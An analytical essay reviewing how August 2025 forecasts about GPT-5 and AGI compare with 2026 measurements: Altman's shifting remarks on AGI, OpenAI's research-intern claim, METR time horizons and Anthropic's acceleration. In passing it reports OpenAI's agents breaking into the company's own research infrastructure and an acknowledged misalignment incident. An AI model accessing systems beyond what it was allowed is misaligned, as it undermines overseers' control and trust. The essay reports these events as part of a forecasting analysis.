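On 16 December, after Google's Gemini 3 had set off an internal "Code Red" at OpenAI, Altman gave an interview in which he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" (Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*). He said it hadn't changed the world much but would in the long term. In 2024 he had predicted that AGI would whoosh by with little effect on society (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*). He described a "fuzzy period" in which some people, and a growing number, thought AI companies had built AGI. He wanted to define superintelligence next, and suggested it mean a system that does a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even with AI's help.

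Altman said the mistake had been never defining AGI. But OpenAI's charter does define it, and nobody had shown that any model as of December 2025 met that definition. At the August briefing, he had listed continual learning among the abilities GPT-5 lacked. A profile of Pachocki, published with the transcript of the October livestream, quotes him in March 2026 as still calling continual learning "the thing that we're building". Altman had changed what he was willing to call AGI while an ability he had said it needed was still missing. Anyone who shortened their timeline because of this interview would have been responding to a proposed change in how the term is used.

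### The claim to have met the first goal

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is more specific than Pachocki's description in October, but OpenAI published it at the same time as it claimed to have met it, so it was a weaker test than one set in advance. The main figures come from OpenAI's records of how its research staff use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code).

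| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, mid-August | More than $600 a day at API prices |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 a day |
| Agent working time per human workday, mid-August | 3.1 eight-hour days (less than one before June) |
| Experiments per active experimenter, August | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in which a person intervened | More than half |

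Most of these figures measure how much OpenAI uses agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays show how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had far more computing power in 2026 than in 2025. The company acknowledges this, and warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than the individual measures suggest. As agents take over the easy parts, researchers spend more of their time on the parts agents cannot do, and those parts limit the overall pace.

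Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. It excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may have raised or lowered the measured rates. In more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once.

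That does not disprove the claim, since human interns also work under direction and need help. An assistant is worth having whenever checking its work takes less time than doing the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* therefore set too strict a standard in October when it argued that, because someone would have to check its work, no AI intern would be useful until it was completely accurate. But the figure covers tasks of at most one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days, and the company says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. An outsider can accept that OpenAI has something like an intern for short, well-specified work, but has less reason to accept it for the longest tasks in the definition.

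The March 2028 goal requires agents to do much more high-level planning, the work they did least. In August it was still a minimal share of their output, and people set the priorities, judged the results and decided what to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher. Its figures show agents doing more and longer work within projects that people had chosen, but they give little indication of how soon agents will choose projects well.

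OpenAI's tone had changed by then. In the same announcement, the company said it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In a separate post about the dangers of faster progress, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

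OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, its next whole-numbered model, in the same terms. In August 2025 it had given GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user at once, and Altman had advertised it as an expert in any topic. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top category on its own scale for dangerous abilities, and moved work on the model into more secure research environments. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The page also claims state-of-the-art results in cybersecurity and other fields, so OpenAI was still advertising the model's power, but now together with its restrictions.

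### Why Altman stopped relying on the word

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, counted GPT-5's rollout among the biggest reasons AI companies had become reluctant to talk about AGI. But Altman was already questioning the term months before the launch. In December 2024, according to Windows Central, he said it became less useful as AI approached it. In January 2025, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quoted him as saying that one could find people who would call any of OpenAI's five levels AGI.

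| Date | Altman on AGI |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Asking whether a system is AGI has become "too coarse" |
| December 2024 | The term gets less useful as AI gets closer |
| January 2025 | OpenAI is confident that it knows how to build AGI |
| January 2025 | Some people would call any of the five levels AGI |
| June 2025 | What AGI is mostly "doesn't matter" |
| 6 August 2025 | GPT-5 lacks important things that AGI needs |
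| Launch week, August 2025 | AGI is "not a super useful term" |
| October 2025 | The term is "hugely overloaded" |
| December 2025 | AGI "kinda went whooshing by" |

Altman had already been giving this opinion for nine months when users complained about GPT-5, so their complaints cannot have caused it. He repeated the argument in launch week when asked about GPT-5, and newspapers began debating whether AI had hit a wall only the following week. He could have repeated it to limit the damage from the complaints, but that cannot be why he first made it.

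Altman may have been preparing people for a modest model. By June he knew that GPT-4.5 had disappointed and that GPT-5 would merge existing technology, and in July he asked the public for accurate expectations. But he also told Theo Von that GPT-5 was smarter than people in almost every way and promised journalists a PhD-level expert, so he was not consistently lowering expectations. Damage control better explains what he said at the August dinner. The apology was plainly part of it, and his mention of better models that OpenAI could not offer may have been too, since he and Pachocki described OpenAI's internal lead more modestly in October.

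The vagueness of the term "AGI" explains much of OpenAI's move away from it. Forecasters also find the term vague, and Pachocki's account of abilities arriving separately is a good reason to prefer narrower milestones. But Altman was selective about when he treated it as vague. In the same month that he pointed out how many things people called AGI, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build it "as we have traditionally understood it", which assumes that the traditional meaning was clear enough. The Daily Upside suggested that OpenAI was backing away because language models might never lead to AGI, and cited LeCun's criticism of scaling. Neither Altman nor Pachocki said anything to suggest that this was their reason. Pachocki thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away, and OpenAI was committing about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure.

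The term AGI had legal consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Goldman, if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its access to OpenAI's future technology. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. Goldman also cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress might complicate such a declaration. A vague term would have given OpenAI more freedom to decide whether to declare AGI. But a company that wanted to use the clause would be unlikely to call the term useless, and playing it down could equally have been meant to reassure Microsoft.

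If the clause were the main reason Altman disliked the term "AGI", his language should have changed once OpenAI and Microsoft settled their dispute and announced a restructured partnership on 28 October 2025. But he called the term "overloaded" that same day and still disliked it in December, so the clause cannot be the main reason. He did become more willing to say that OpenAI might already have built AGI, which fits the idea that the clause had made him careful. It is unclear how far the clause still constrained him because, according to the commentator behind Enlightened Spectator, OpenAI did not publish the full terms of the revised version. The clause also could not explain why people outside OpenAI, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, began urging the industry to talk less about AGI in the summer of 2025.

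Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. He said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI only in private with their investors, and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. The motive is plausible, because governments find it harder to regulate something that nobody will define, but Tegmark offered no evidence that it was Altman's.

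OpenAI's later actions count against Tegmark's argument. In October 2025, less than three months after the CNBC interview, the company publicly set a date for automating AI research, which would alarm a regulator more than the word AGI. In September 2026 it wrote that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. By then, OpenAI's own agents had broken into its research infrastructure and political pressure was much greater, so this later position is weak evidence about Altman's motives in August 2025. The October goals are better evidence, though OpenAI kept some of the freedom Tegmark objected to, because it wrote its own definition of an AI research intern and decided when it had built one.

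## How the August 2025 forecasts compare with later measurements

By November 2026, developers had released enough new models to check forecasts from the time of GPT-5's launch. Three forecasts about GPT-5 from August and September 2025 were specific enough to compare with later evidence, as was the claim that AI had reached a plateau.

### Greenblatt's doubling time

Greenblatt expected METR's 50% time horizon to double about every 170 days for two years or so. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, 182 days after GPT-5. Starting from METR's estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 on its newer task suite, his rate gives

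214 × 2^(182/170) ≈ 449 minutes, or about 7.5 hours.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. An increase from 214 minutes to 12 hours in that time implies a doubling every 104 days. The same calculation gives more mixed results for two other models.

| Model | Days after GPT-5 | Horizon at 170 days per doubling | METR's estimate | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
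|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 5.6 hours | 5.3 hours | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 182 | 7.5 hours | about 12 hours | 104 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 392 | 17.6 hours | about 40 hours, on a later suite | 112 days |

On one set of tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was almost exactly what Greenblatt's rate predicted. But on METR's original suite, which he had used for his forecast, the horizon rose from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is a doubling every 102 days, faster than he had forecast.

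The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 are not strictly comparable, because only the second includes METR's correction of March 2026. Aigazine reported that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 before the correction was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from six to nearly 98 hours. If the correction lowered GPT-5's figure by the full 20 per cent, Greenblatt's rate would predict only six hours for Opus 4.6, and the actual doubling time would be 88 days. The mismatch therefore probably makes his forecast look more accurate than it was. However, the 7.5 hours that his rate predicts from GPT-5's uncorrected figure falls inside the wide interval for Opus 4.6, so that result alone does not refute his forecast.

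A METR researcher also guessed low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the researcher's median forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By February of that year, Opus 4.6 was within one doubling of the median.

### Why the highest readings could not settle it

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used for Opus 4.6. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, its 50% time horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and small changes in the results shift the estimate a lot. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

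Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached this limit, so its result of at least 16 hours is consistent with a wide range of doubling times. METR also examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider the figures robust. Its policy is to publish an estimate for a public model once it has one it can stand behind, and its tracker had none for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Because METR did not trust the numbers for either model, they cannot show whether the trend had sped up or slowed.

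METR then built a suite with much longer tasks, introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 110 days.

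This is the best evidence that Greenblatt's rate was too slow, though it is second-hand and based on a different set of tasks. He expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, one more doubling would reach two weeks of work. That would happen in late December 2026 if the doubling time is 110 days, or in February 2027 if it is the 170 days he assumed. Both dates are about a year earlier than he forecast.

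### The plateau claim

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5. That rise took 392 days, a rate of about 16 points a year.

The rate of improvement before GPT-5 depends on the starting date. By Epoch AI's scores, the best model improved by about 17 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-5, but by only 12 a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5. The later rate lies between the two. Epoch AI puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, found a rate of 16.4 since August 2025.

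The same data gave some support to those who saw a plateau in August 2025. GPT-5 scored only 3.2 points more than o3, released 113 days earlier, a rate of about 10 points a year. The best score hardly moved for the next three months. GPT-5 Pro reached 150.3 in October, and GPT-5.1 was at the same level in November. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on 18 November, which brought the average gain since GPT-5 back up to about 14 points a year. The pause was too short to distinguish from the ordinary gap between major releases.

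A steady rise of 14 to 16 points a year is strong evidence against a stall, but it is not evidence that progress sped up, at least among released models on this index. A difference of two points a year over 13 months is too small to mean much, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is 151.5 to 158.4.

Progress on the index has been steady but still fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of short timelines, estimates as a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is 3.4 doublings, or one every 115 days, close to the 110 days reported from METR's new suite. Greenblatt's predicted doubling time of 170 days would correspond to only about 11 points a year. He had also predicted that progress would feel "relatively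 steady", at roughly the pace of the previous two years, and that part of his forecast held up on the index.

### Evidence of a speed-up inside Anthropic

The main evidence that progress has accelerated comes from a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to its internal data and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

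Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold.

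A company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the field as a whole does not speed up. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was six points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and by late November Opus 4.5 had drawn level. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration was this kind of catching up. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

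Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but both findings can be true if the extra spending went on other things, such as staff and experiments.

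Forecasters reacted far more strongly to the report than they had to GPT-5. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to the end of 2029 in the weeks after GPT-5's launch, but he now wrote that the "intelligence explosion" seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all" (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)). Mowshowitz (in *Quickly, There's No Time*) thought some people were overreacting and that most of the report should not have surprised them. Doubling the assumed pace because of one heavily redacted report about one company carries much the same risk as halving it because of GPT-5.

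### GPT-6's training compute

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cautioned that shortages of good pre-training text, or of the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning, could prove harder to overcome than it expected, and that a return to the old growth rate might not last long.

Testing the forecast requires a compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI does not usually disclose compute figures for its models. Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores, but doing so for Astra would assume a link between compute and capability that GPT-5 had already put in doubt. The forecast cannot be tested until someone estimates Astra's compute from independent evidence, such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. Even then, the result could depend on whether the estimate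 includes the compute for any larger model that OpenAI used to generate Astra's training data.

### Eth's forecast about the story

In an August 2025 post that Mowshowitz quotes, AI commentator Daniel Eth suggested that when another company passed GPT-5, the story could quickly change from "AI is hitting a wall" to OpenAI having lost "the Mandate of Heaven" to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI.

Other companies' models had beaten GPT-5 on particular tests from the start, as Grok 4 did on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but those results had little effect on the prevailing narrative. The clearest test came in November, when Gemini 3 Pro became the first model from another company to pass GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Opus 4.5, released six days later, had a much longer time horizon than GPT-5. Google's model prompted the "Code Red" at OpenAI, and by December Altman was explaining to Kantrowitz how OpenAI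 planned to win. This fits the second half of Eth's forecast well, since the question had become whether OpenAI was still ahead.

The first half of Eth's forecast was less accurate, because beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive did not recover as quickly as he suggested. The Metaculus median for general AI was still moving later at the end of January 2026. People can see which company leads on the day a model comes out, but changing their minds about AGI took several more months. Greenblatt, at least, did so only after Opus 4.6 and experiments of his own.

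Google's lead was also short and narrow. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index on 11 December, about halfway between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Eth forecast what people would say, and he was at least half right about that, but they could infer little about the pace of the field from the change of leader.

### Tests and real research

Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still deny that AGI is close, because the tests mostly use the easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning best.

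METR's November update included tasks meant to address this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor, whose tests had rated GPT-5 mid-tier in 2025, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The two tasks are small samples of judgement, but much of a researcher's work is choosing which experiments to run, so the failure to design useful evaluations is directly relevant to forecasts of automated AI research.

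Records of agents at work inside AI companies are better evidence, because nobody designed those tasks to be easy to mark. Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He accepts that up to a tenfold gap was to be expected, because METR times people who are new to a project. That difference in experience still leaves a three- or fourfold gap unexplained.

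Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on how much reliability one requires. OpenAI reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
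| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's success curve to the two rates for each month gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points a month are too few to test whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80% horizon is extrapolated well beyond the observed rates. The pattern would still make sense if agents were getting better at long tasks while continuing to fail some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions. Researchers may also have changed what they asked agents to do as the models improved, and OpenAI warns that this affects its figures.

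By this estimate, OpenAI's agents in October 2026 could handle real research tasks about as long as those GPT-5 managed on METR's tests in August 2025. A forecaster who took GPT-5's two-hour horizon to mean two hours of a researcher's work was therefore more than a year early. Progress on real work still looks quick at the 50 per cent success level, though slower than on METR's tests, where the horizon doubled every 110 days.

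OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run its models. iXBT reports that staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought themselves better than the agents at choosing promising research. One employee was unsure how long that advantage would last. In a staff survey, researchers nevertheless said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months.

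GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows the same unevenness in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) found that it solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and reported that most feedback was negative.
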